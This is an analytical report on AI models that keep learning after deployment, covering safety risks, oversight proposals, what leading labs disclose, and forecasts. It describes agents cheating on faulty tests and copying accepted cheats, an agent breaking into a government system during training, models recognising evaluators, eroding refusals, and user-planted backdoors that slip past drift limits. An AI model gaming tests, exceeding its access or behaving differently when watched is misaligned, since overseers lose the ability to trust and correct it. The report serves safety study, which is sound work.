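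OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", so the agent was not a product in public use. Nobody has reported that it was learning while in use.

The more worrying part for learning from deployment is the delay before anyone noticed the break-in, which happened on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, and emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. A model that updates every five hours, as Composer did, would update about 260 times in the 54 days before 12 August. If its reward had counted retrieving the data as a success, the model would have trained on that success long before anyone knew about the break-in.

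### How ordinary feedback could wear down refusals

A model can also become less safe without any single accident. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, six months after a thorough safety evaluation. CodeBot has since learned more about exploiting software vulnerabilities from conversations with many security researchers. It may also have learned to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and to answer them more carefully.

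CodeBot's refusals have weakened too. When it refuses a request, users sometimes object, for example by saying they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot trains on user satisfaction, it learns that giving in after an objection usually goes well, and it refuses less and less over thousands of conversations.

Suppose 98 of every 100 users who object are honest and two are criminals. All 100 are satisfied if CodeBot gives in, and the criminals' victims never see the conversation. The feedback therefore contains no evidence against giving in, and collecting more of it won't help.

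CodeBot is imaginary, but researchers have measured similar losses. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports tests of models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in every model, and the losses grew as training continued.

Harmless training data can have the same effect. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave several small models safety training and then trained them further on ordinary material. In one case, a model with 7 billion weights gave harmful answers to 10.5 per cent of harmful requests after the safety training and 70.1 per cent after the further training. The rate rose in every variant they tried.

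Zhang and colleagues blame the stock phrases that models use to refuse. Half of one Llama model's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening for its replies to harmless requests appeared in only about 1 per cent. In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. The refusal therefore seems to have little connection to the rest of what the model knows, so later training easily overwrites it. Safety answers that explained what was wrong with each request lasted better, but the rate of harmful replies after further training was still between 59 and 70 per cent.

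These were small models with brief safety training, and nobody trained them on user feedback. The leading companies' models have had far more safety training, so the percentages are a poor guide to how fast those models would change. The direction of change is still a concern because, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out, the remedies for forgetting mostly aim to preserve performance on tasks. Replaying old programming problems, for example, does little to preserve a refusal to write malware. A developer would also have to replay harmful requests, but Zhang and colleagues note that models often lose safety behaviour even when their new training data include safety examples.

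Freezing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven frozen models save notes from harmless tasks only. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, and all seven carried out more of them with the notes than without. These are the results on one test of web agents:

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out with no notes (%) | With notes (%) | With other text of the same length (%) |
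|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |

The last column shows that the content of the notes, not the length of the context, caused the change. Notes about successful tasks describe how to get things done but not when to stop. When Zhao and colleagues added notes about refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also refused some harmless ones. A company can at least read such notes and delete them.

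### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up bad habits from one another as well as from users. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them working on programming problems that each included one faulty test that a correct program couldn't pass. Agents had instructions to report the problem if they couldn't finish honestly, and not to write code that singled out the test.

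Agents working alone broke this rule 7 per cent of the time. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of agents that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't stop this. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

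Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy cheats. They may treat acceptance as permission, and the record shows them a method that works. Both probably matter, since agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones but still copied many of the rejected ones. Warnings from honest agents helped limit cheating, which was at 12 per cent after three rounds in networks of 256 agents, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so capable agents don't inevitably cheat when they are put in a team.

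All these agents had fixed weights, so their habits depended on what was in their context. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39 per cent of the time, not much above the 32 per cent baseline.

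Learning from deployment could make such a habit permanent. An accepted cheat looks like a success, so an update would make cheating more likely. On these problems, agents that had seen a teammate's cheat would produce about 13 times as many rewarded cheats as agents working alone. Averaging over many agents wouldn't remove the habit, because they would all have picked it up from one another. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data do lasting damage, and not every real task will include a faulty test. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which agents that initially behaved well increasingly broke rules when doing so earned rewards, and successful violations spread quickly through groups.

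### Users who teach the model badly on purpose

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of users deliberately teaching a chatbot to behave badly. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of those posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, and Microsoft published little about how Tay learned. The case is therefore good evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but weaker evidence that they can easily change a network's weights.

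The news site Transformer argues that users could easily make a model racist if it updated after every piece of feedback. Updating on a large batch of feedback gives some protection, because a few hostile users have little influence over an update that also draws on a million others. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel worries about a subtler attack, in which users plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular cue triggers. The attacker need not be a user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an agent's logs can contain malicious web pages, and that training on those logs could teach the agent unsafe behaviour.

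A large batch protects common behaviour much better than rare behaviour. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, hostile users supply about 0.1 per cent of the feedback on an ordinary request. But if ten honest users ask about an obscure piece of software in a week, an attacker who sends 90 messages about it that week supplies 90 per cent of the feedback.

A developer could refuse to train on any lesson that only a few users have taught. That would block many attacks, but also discard the rare cases and local knowledge that make live use valuable. Personal add-ons also limit the damage, because a user who corrupts one affects only the people who share it.

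Frequent updates make it harder to screen the training data. A company that trains on old logs has months to look for suspicious patterns, while one that updates every five hours has to rely on automatic filters. An attacker can also try an attack, see how the next version responds and adjust it the same day.

### Safety tests of an earlier version

A safety evaluation covers the model evaluators tested. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that machine-learning students learn to treat mixing training and testing as "almost a sin". According to Transformer, she warned that all the earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if models keep learning after release.

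The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Experts question the model at length and write a report. For a frozen model, the report remains accurate until the next version, but if the model learns from use, each update makes the report a little less reliable, and nobody knows when it stops being useful. Testing the model constantly could create another problem, because the tests might end up in the training data and teach the model to pass them. The developer can exclude the evaluators' accounts from training, but only if it knows which accounts they are.

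Other safeguards also depend on the model staying fixed. A published description of its abilities goes out of date as the model learns. If the model harms someone, investigators have to work out whether the fault came from the original training or from something it learned later.

The Initiative says that the EU's AI Act, Britain's approach and US executive orders all assume a clear line between developing a model and deploying it. It doesn't cite particular provisions, and its claim is only partly right about the EU. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, as adopted in 2024, allows for adapting after deployment. If a provider substantially changes a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the system needs a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for a system that keeps learning, as long as the provider set out the changes at the first assessment. That could work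 for a system with one narrow job, but specifying in advance what a general assistant will learn from millions of people is much harder.

Testing every update before release, as Cursor did with Composer, removes much of the problem. Learning from deployment then becomes a rapid series of ordinary releases, and every version users get has passed the same tests. But only automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle. Experts need weeks to find out what information about weapons a model can provide, so they can examine only an occasional version.

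Slow changes can also pass every test. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 requests has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so each version looks as safe as the one before. After 100 updates, or three weeks at Composer's pace, the model refuses only 85 per cent. If the developer compares each version with the original instead, a standard test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the decline after 30 updates, or six days.

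Rare failures are harder to find. Even if a model passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million harmful requests.

### Drift limits, logs and inspections

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could limit how far a model may move from its tested state and require a new evaluation whenever it exceeds the limit. The comparison with the original version is a simple example. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Suppose the limit applies to the average KL divergence from the original model over a fixed set of requests. If the model starts opening every answer with a friendly greeting, the average might rise by 0.5. A backdoor that completely changes one answer in 100,000, with a divergence of 10 on that answer, would raise it by only 0.0001. The limit would flag the greeting but miss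 the backdoor. Limits on specific dangerous behaviours are more useful, but they cover only the behaviours somebody thought to test.

The Initiative also wants developers to log what their models learn from deployment. Logs let OpenAI find the Medicare break-in weeks later. With logs and old checkpoints, a developer could trace a fault to a particular batch, restore the version from before that batch and retrain without it. But a log of what went into an update doesn't show what the model learned from it, and keeping users' conversations for this purpose adds to the privacy problem.

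A more ambitious proposal is to separate the parts of a network that produce safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. Ordinary networks aren't divided this way, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a partial substitute, a training method that preserves the internal patterns linked to refusing. Attacks succeeded about as often against models further trained with this method as against the original model. This is encouraging, but a model that learns from deployment would have to keep those patterns intact through hundreds of updates while some of its users tried to break them.

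Developers could also check those internal patterns directly after each update. The Initiative gives the hypothetical example of monitoring 50 features that together produce refusals. This would be quicker than testing thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for studying the inside of a network mostly describe it at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through training.

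Patel proposes inspecting models monthly or quarterly instead of only once before release. At Composer's pace, a model would go through about 145 updates between monthly inspections and nearly 440 between quarterly ones. Inspections could catch gradual drift and give experts time for difficult tests, but a bad update could do harm for weeks before the next inspection, so every update would also need automatic checks.

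Patel also argues that governments shouldn't lock in safety rules now, because the technology will soon look different. That is a good reason not to write laws that assume models will always be frozen. It is a weaker reason to skip checks before release, since most models in use are still frozen and these checks give an accurate picture of them. A rule could require a test before release and further tests for as long as the model keeps changing. Patel expects companies that learn from deployment to feel pressure to release their best models sooner, which would leave less time for the first test.

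For a product like Cursor Tab, automatic tests and a quick way to restore the previous version are probably enough, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. An agent that can break into a government website also needs firm limits on what it can reach, since restoring its old weights doesn't undo what it has done.

### How learning could make a model safer

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience increases some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. But they also expect safety benefits from it that a frozen model can't offer.

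A fixed system can become unsuitable when the world changes, such as when a piece of hardware fails or a pandemic alters how people live. An agent that keeps learning could adjust. It could also detect that its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change it. This is an advantage over a frozen model, which repeats the same hurtful mistake with every user until the next release. However, it works only for harm that people notice and show to the agent. Many users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, and the staff who ran the Medicare portal weren't in the conversation.

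Silver and Sutton claim that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error, which also counts in favour of a learning agent. Cursor's repair of Composer's reward supports this claim for mistakes that show up quickly. With a cycle of about five hours, such a correction can reach users the same day. But a frozen model can sometimes be fixed before its next version too, as OpenAI showed when it quickly rolled back GPT-4o.

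Lastly, Silver and Sutton think the slowness of the physical world could act as a natural brake on how fast AI improves itself. Even a drug designed with AI needs lengthy trials. The brake would be weak in software and mathematics, where an agent can get results in seconds. Long delays also slow the discovery of mistakes. If a health assistant's advice does harm only after a year, the assistant will have given it to a year's worth of users before anyone can correct it.

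## What the leading AI companies did between 2024 and 2026

A model that learns from its users poses dangers today only if someone has released one. Several leading companies train on some of their users' conversations, but this can mean three quite different things and is not necessarily learning from deployment.

A company can train its models on how people use them in several ways. Suppose someone gives a chatbot a thumbs-down for inventing a train time. The company can add the conversation to the trillions of tokens that train a later model. It can use the thumbs-down, along with other ratings and reactions, as part of the reward that shapes which answers the next version learns to prefer. Or it can keep updating the model already in use, every few hours or days, on what users have just done with it, so the chatbot's weights may be different by the evening. Cursor openly does the last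 of these, but it is much harder to tell what the makers of the big chatbots do.

### What would count as evidence

Privacy terms show what a company may do with conversations, but a company with permission to train on chats may never do so. A list of a particular model's training data is better evidence, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of this data for general-purpose models. Neither document shows how a company used a thumbs-down, so confirming that user reactions served as a reward requires a description of the reward.

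Frequent new versions would be only weak evidence of live updates, because developers save checkpoints throughout training and could release one every day from a run that uses only simulated tasks. To confirm live updates, the company would have to explain that the weights changed because of what users did, as Cursor has said of Tab and Composer.

Outsiders could also test for live updates by inventing 40 words with definitions, picking 20 at random and using those in many conversations from accounts that allow training. A few days later, they would use new accounts, with web search and memory switched off, to ask the model to choose the correct definition of each of the 40 words from four options. A model that had learned nothing would get about 5 of the 20 planted words right by guessing, and 12 or more about once in a thousand tries. The other 20 words would show whether the definitions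 were easy to guess. A clear success, with no new release in between, would be strong evidence of live updates. A failure would be much weaker evidence against them, because the company might have filtered out the strange words, or the words might have had too little effect in a large batch of training data.

### OpenAI's use of ratings

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is the clearest statement by a leading lab that users' reactions served as a reward. According to the same account, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, the company tested many small changes to the training separately, combined those it liked, and ran the result through its release checks.

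During this training, the model writes new answers to a set of prompts, and the reward signals score them. Users haven't rated these answers, so OpenAI presumably trained a network on old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to predict how users would rate them, much as Meta did with hearts. A user's rating could therefore affect ChatGPT months later, but not the version the user had rated.

In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered "yes" for data from ChatGPT and Codex, which documents the reuse of logs. It answered "no" for interactions with Astra, but that answer covers only the model as released and doesn't rule out a future version that learns from Astra's conversations.

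### Anthropic's terms

Until 2025, Anthropic made little use of consumers' chats in training. That August, it changed its consumer terms and asked people with free and paid personal accounts whether it could train on their new conversations and coding sessions. If they agreed, it could keep the data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The setting was on by default, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing it agreed. Users could turn it off later, but that wouldn't remove their conversations from models Anthropic had already trained. The change did not apply to business, government or education accounts, or to developers using Anthropic's API.

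Under its current notice on model training, Anthropic may train on three kinds of conversations: those that users submit as feedback, those it has flagged for breaking its usage policy, and those of users who have "opted in". Users who failed to notice the setting can count as having opted in. The company may also reuse this material for later models.

These rules suit the reuse of logs much better than live updates. A company that updates a model every five hours can discard each batch the same day, and Cursor prefers fresh data. Five years is long enough to train several generations of models on the same conversation. According to the notice, Anthropic decides how long to keep data based partly on how long it is useful for future versions and partly on how long the company might need it to explain a model's behaviour.

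The human feedback described in the notice as a source of reward comes from reviewers who compare several answers to the same prompt and who may not be users. Anthropic's terms allow it to train on feedback, so it could also be turning users' ratings into a reward, but the notice doesn't show that it does. Anthropic is less likely to be updating models live, at least for developers, because it has promised them never to change the weights behind a model name.

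### The claim that Grok 4.20 improved every week

Elon Musk's company xAI released its chatbot Grok 4.20 as a public beta on 17 February 2026. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) reports that earlier Grok models were static after release, whereas the new one had a "Rapid Learning Architecture" and would update its capabilities every week based on how people used it. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys the model, collects feedback, lets the model learn from it, and checks the result with A/B tests before the next release. If "learn" means training the weights, this is the same process as Composer's, run about a thirtieth as often.

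Musk himself claims less in the statements these reports cite. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, on the blog of a Tesla accessories shop, quotes him as saying that "major upgrades are still landing every week". This describes a release schedule. An upgrade could be weights trained on users' feedback, weights trained on something else, or a new feature that doesn't change the weights. Doolpa adds that Musk described a way to improve the model without a full retraining cycle, but ordinary further training from an existing checkpoint would also fit that description.

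The dates look like a series of ordinary releases. The second beta came on 3 March, two weeks after the first, with five specific improvements. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* lists a custom agents feature on 4 March and a full announcement on 9 March. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, uses a model name ending in 0309, which looks like the date of that announcement. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists one version of the reasoning model, with a release date of 14 April. If xAI had released new weights every week after 9 March, it would have put out five more versions by then.

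The simplest reading is that xAI released versions quickly during a short beta period and used feedback to decide what to fix. It could still have kept changing the model in its own app while giving developers a fixed copy, but the reports that the model learned from use every week are secondhand, and one comes from an accessory shop.

xAI had made vaguer statements of this kind before. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X in July 2025, CBS News quoted the company as saying that thanks to X's millions of users, "we are able to quickly identify and update the model". People can report a problem without their messages ever becoming training data, and engineers can then fix it by hand.

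xAI also tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic. It introduced the model without an announcement between 1 and 14 November 2025 and compared it with the one it was replacing. Users preferred the new version 64.78 per cent of the time, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X rolls out Grok 4.1 model, end-to-end encrypted Chat*. Such a comparison does not change either model. If xAI used it only to choose between the two, the choice carried at most one bit of information about what users want, however many took part.

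### Cursor's data in Grok

SpaceX bought Cursor in June 2026, for $60 billion according to NeuronFeed. The purchase gave SpaceX's AI division, which took the name SpaceXAI in early July, a popular coding product and the team behind the best-known live training loop.

It first used Cursor's data for a larger and slower kind of training. In a post that Backlist reproduces, Musk wrote that a new foundation model with 1.5 trillion weights had finished training and that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into its supplementary training, with more to come. He said fine-tuning was still under way and reinforcement learning would follow a few days later. The result was Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as "trained alongside Cursor". NeuronFeed reports that the Cursor data amounted to trillions of tokens.

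At that scale, the material can't be mainly records of users accepting or rejecting suggestions. It probably includes a lot of code and many long records of agents at work, but these accounts don't specify how much came from customers' sessions. This practice reuses logs, and the amount would be a noticeable fraction of an ordinary pretraining dataset.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes the next model more fully. Grok 4.6 was released on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5. The company first gave it a longer supplementary training run on engineering data and selected text written by other models. It then had Grok 4.5 produce new worked examples for fine-tuning, and used other models to filter out the bad ones. Finally, Grok 4.6 practised on many kinds of agent tasks in artificial environments, including web development and computer-aided design. The announcement does not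 mention training on live use. Although five weeks between models is fast, the company seems to have used the method that Patel criticises, giving the model more practice before release.

Grok 4.5 also shows how a model can change often without learning from its users. During its private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, Musk said that reinforcement learning was still steadily improving the model, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. If an employee complained about an answer on Monday and got a better one on Friday, the improvement could have come entirely from practice tasks the employee never saw, rather than from the complaint.

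The same goes for the July 2026 social media talk about daily checkpoints. It is a rumour, and even if a company confirmed it, we would only learn how often that company saves or releases new weights.

### Google, Meta and Tencent

Google has published research on models whose weights change during use. Its Titans design, from December 2024, pairs a large frozen model with a small memory network. According to Transformer, the small network changes its own weights whenever the input differs from what it predicted. If a product kept those changes after the session, it would be learning from deployment.

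The later Nested Learning work went further, but its test model, HOPE, was small, with 0.76 to 1.3 billion weights. It forgot less than standard models did, but Google's tests didn't show whether it could pick up new skills in real use. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton wrote that it still seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Both projects are evidence that Google takes the problem seriously, but not evidence about the Gemini that people use.

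Meta tested heart reactions as a reward on real users. The experiment is as well documented as anything in this field, but the documentation doesn't show that the method became a regular part of Meta's training.

Among the big Chinese companies, Tencent has documented the slower kind of learning in its code-completion service, where it trained new versions on the code that programmers ended up with. Chinese labs that release their models' weights for anyone to download face an additional obstacle, because when another company runs a downloaded copy, that company receives the users' reactions. Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5, so Cursor, not Kimi's maker, learned from Composer's users.

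Below, "documented" means that a company described the practice in a required disclosure or a technical paper. "Stated" means that the company or its chief executive described it less formally, and "reported" means that the claim comes from someone else.

| Date | Company and event | Kind of learning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Google publishes Titans | Weights that change in use, as research only | Documented |
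| April 2025 | OpenAI adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down to GPT-4o's reward | Reactions as a reward | Stated |
| 2025 | Meta tests hearts as a reward on live users | Reactions as a reward | Documented |
| August 2025 | Anthropic asks to train on consumers' chats | Reuse of logs | Documented as permission |
| November 2025 | xAI compares Grok 4.1 with the older model in live traffic | A test, with no training | Stated |
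| February 2026 | xAI improves Grok 4.20 weekly from use | Possibly live updates | Reported |
| 2026 | Tencent trains code completion on programmers' final code | Reuse of logs | Documented |
| July 2026 | SpaceXAI trains Grok 4.5 on Cursor data | Reuse of logs | Stated |
| July 2026 | Labs make new checkpoints daily | Unknown | Rumoured |
| 2026 | OpenAI lists ChatGPT and Codex data for GPT-6 Astra | Reuse of logs | Documented |

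### Outside assessments and the problem of silence

Outside observers mostly agreed that the leading models did not learn from their conversations. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that deployed models from Anthropic and OpenAI "learn nothing from their conversations with users", and that continual learning at scale was still far off by the standards of AI. Transformer wrote the same month that praising a model in a chat doesn't affect its weights. Patel judged the labs similarly in a June essay, but treated Cursor Tab as an exception.

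They were right about the model a person is talking to. But "nothing" is too strong for a company's products as a whole, because GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward shows that praise could already affect a later version. None of these observers had inside access to training, and the Initiative itself notes that companies reveal little about how often they update their models.

Both January assessments came before the Grok 4.20 beta, and Patel's came after it. Later evidence mostly supports them. OpenAI's answer about GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's September system card with its final snapshots, and the description of Grok 4.6 all fit the usual practice of training a model and then releasing it.

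A company's silence is weak evidence about how it trains its models. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes didn't describe the changes in enough detail. Hundreds of millions of people were using a model trained with a new reward, and the public learned about the reward only because the result was embarrassing. xAI ran Grok 4.1 for two weeks before announcing it.

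Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain lab updates a model from live use, and that a lab that did so would disclose it 40 per cent of the time. If the lab says nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 0.20.$$

A company's silence about a training method is stronger evidence that it didn't use the method when it has a reason to advertise it. Musk had advertised Grok's weekly upgrades in February, so if Grok 4.6 had learned from live use, its announcement in August would have been an obvious place to say so. An explicit "no" in a legally required document is stronger evidence still, because a false answer could bring penalties.

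### Why companies might hold back

Training on deployment data is commercially attractive because customers pay for the work that produces the data, and SpaceX now owns a company whose data Musk emphasized. But the most valuable users are also the least willing to have their data used for training. Anthropic's terms for schools bar it from training models on customers' content, and such exclusions are usual in AI companies' contracts with businesses and other institutions.

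Patel's argument in particular faces a serious difficulty, because most of the organisational work that Patel wants models to learn from happens in accounts whose contracts forbid training by default. That leaves consumers' chats, which are plentiful but contain less office work, and the people who allow training on their chats may not be typical consumers.

Some businesses object even to having their data stored. Bonifacic (2026) reports in Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that from November enterprise customers could keep their prompts and the models' responses on their own servers. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, had mentioned Fable's retention rules among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. A company can store conversations without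 training on them, but it can't train on conversations it never holds. Customers who would leave over storage are unlikely to accept a model that learns from them every few hours unless they get something in return.

European and British privacy law lets people ask a company to delete or correct their personal data. Anthropic's privacy notice gives the company a month to respond, with up to two more for complicated requests. Anthropic also warns that it may not always be able to correct a false statement about somebody in a model's output, because of how the models work. A company can easily delete a stored conversation and train the next yearly model without it. But a model that updates every five hours would go through about 145 versions in that first month, each built on the one before. To be certain of removing the conversation's influence, the company would have to go back to the last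 version trained without it and retrain all the later ones.

Developers who build software on a model have a more practical objection. A program that relies on the model for invoices in a certain format can break when the weights change, even if the new version is better on average. Fixed model names solve this problem, which is probably why xAI's model appeared under one at Cloudflare.

The labs can also improve their models by using AI to help build the next AI. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The work happens inside the company, so it doesn't require customers' consent.

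A business might still agree to training if no one else benefited from it. Transformer notes that Google already lets Vertex AI customers adapt Gemini with LoRA add-ons. A bank could have a private add-on trained on its own agents' work, which would adapt Gemini to the bank without improving Google's shared model.

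## How soon deployment could become the main source of improvement

Forecasts about learning from deployment often conflate three milestones that could be years apart. The first is useful learning in a narrow product, which recommender systems and Cursor Tab have already achieved. The second is routine learning from deployment in a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time), which no leading lab has yet documented. The third, and furthest off, is when deployment improves such models more than all their training before release does.

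Outsiders would find it hard to tell when deployment had become the main source of improvement. A lab could check by training its next model twice, with and without learning from users. Suppose the old model scores 50 on some test, and the new one scores 60 with that training and 57 without it. Deployment then contributed 3 of the 10 points. The result would depend on the test, since a model probably learns more from users about office work than about geometry.

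### The forecasts and how they have fared

Most forecasts come from interviews and informal posts. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a small survey of AI safety researchers and collects predictions by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic; and Zvi Mowshowitz. Amodei gave his views in Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) and later on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel published his first forecast in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to it.

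| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Silver and Sutton | The move to learning from experience is "imminent" | Largely right about practice before release, not about live use |
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Not due |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Not due |
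| July 2025 | Amodei | Continual learning may be easier than it seems | No date to check |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | About a decade to fix this and other weaknesses of agents | Not due |
| December 2025 | Douglas | Probably solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Probably wrong |
| December 2025 | Patel | An early version in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years later | First part roughly right |
| February 2026 | Mowshowitz | Skills and context prove good enough within the year | Disputed |
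| February 2026 | Amodei | A "good chance" of a solution in one to two years | Due from February 2027 |
| June 2026 | Patel | Deployment is the main source of improvement by the end of 2027 | Not due |
| 2026 | Sutton and Javed | Much better continual deep learning in "the next couple years" | Not due |

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in late 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. It doesn't attribute a predicted date to Sutskever, so there is no forecast to check.

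Silver and Sutton sketched how much of the field's effort and computing power goes into reinforcement learning. By that measure they were broadly right, because the leading labs now rely heavily on practice in simulated environments, though live use has played little part in this.

Douglas's prediction has less than four weeks left. In his August 2026 predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel still described continual learning as something to come. In what they have published about their models since then, Anthropic and SpaceXAI describe ordinary training before release. Douglas could still claim success if notes count as continual learning, but counting them would be generous, because the best frozen agent on Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Mowshowitz meant notes and context, which many programmers would agree work well. But he also expected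 this to be clear by now, and it isn't clear to Patel.

Patel has changed his mind a good deal since June 2025, when he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing language models. A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he thought several ideas ought to work. He pictured an AI that works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs-up, after which the base model absorbs what it learned. The new date doesn't strictly contradict the old one, because a model could improve mainly through deployment while still needing far more examples than a person. Patel also describes only what 2027 might look like and gives no probability.

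Even so, the end of 2027 looks too early. Within about 13 months, labs would have to make learning from deployment routine in frontier models and then get more improvement from it than from everything they do before release. Cursor, which has more experience with this than anyone, still attributed Composer 2.5's improvement mainly to better training in simulation.

Amodei compares continual learning to reasoning, which looked like a fundamental obstacle until reinforcement learning largely overcame it. Patel draws a less hopeful lesson from the same history. He says the method seems simple in hindsight, but getting from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took two years.

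The seven researchers who answered the survey disagreed about how likely continual-learning agents are to be widespread within three years. Their estimates spanned 70 percentage points, and five were below 50 per cent. One researcher who said 40 per cent would have given 65 per cent for working prototypes that were not in general use because of cost, reliability or security. The organisers call the survey "fairly low-effort", and seven people are too few to represent the field.

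### How pooled experience could speed up progress

Copies of a model might be able to pool what they have learned, which people can't do directly. In his June 2025 essay, Patel imagines a single AI in effect learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, without further advances in algorithms. A million agents would accumulate about 19,000 years of work every week, though much of it would be repetitive.

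Learning mainly from deployment would reward the company that deployed first. Patel points out that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models had learned this way, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning by waiting, and a rival with a weaker model could have used the time to catch up. He also expects labs to compete for experience by subsidising customers who let them train on difficult, valuable work, or by withholding their best models from those who refuse.

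But a head start might not last. In the earlier model of the millionth consultant, the number of kinds of situation a fleet has met grows with the square root of the number of jobs it has done. Suppose two rivals each do a million jobs a month, and one starts four months earlier. When the second company starts, the first has met about 2,000 kinds of situation. A year later the first has met 4,000 and the second about 3,460, and after three years they have met about 6,320 and 6,000. The first company keeps its lead only if the lead attracts more customers. A company that always had three times its rival's traffic would meet about 1.7 times as many kinds of situation.

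In December 2025, Patel doubted that the first company to make progress would dominate the market. He thought competitors could use the feature to work out how it was built, and similar advantages, such as data from chat users, had done little to put any leading lab ahead of the others. His August predictions are more favourable to the leader, partly because customers would find it hard to abandon a model that had learned their business. That could protect the leader's profits even after rivals had matched its technology.

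### Why learning from the world takes time

Pooling experience across copies of a model doesn't shorten the wait for a result, which is why Silver and Sutton call real-world experience a possible "natural brake". A million copies can run a million trials at once, but they have to see the results before they can improve on them. Suppose a skill takes ten rounds of trial and correction. The model can finish in a day if each round takes an hour, but it needs five years if each takes six months, however many copies take part.

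In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) uses this limit to argue that an AI doing AI research by itself inside a data centre would mostly get better at its own tests. Many people instead expect such a system to rapidly become superintelligent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. They learned to program well because the internet contains actual code, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help, because the data it would need doesn't exist.

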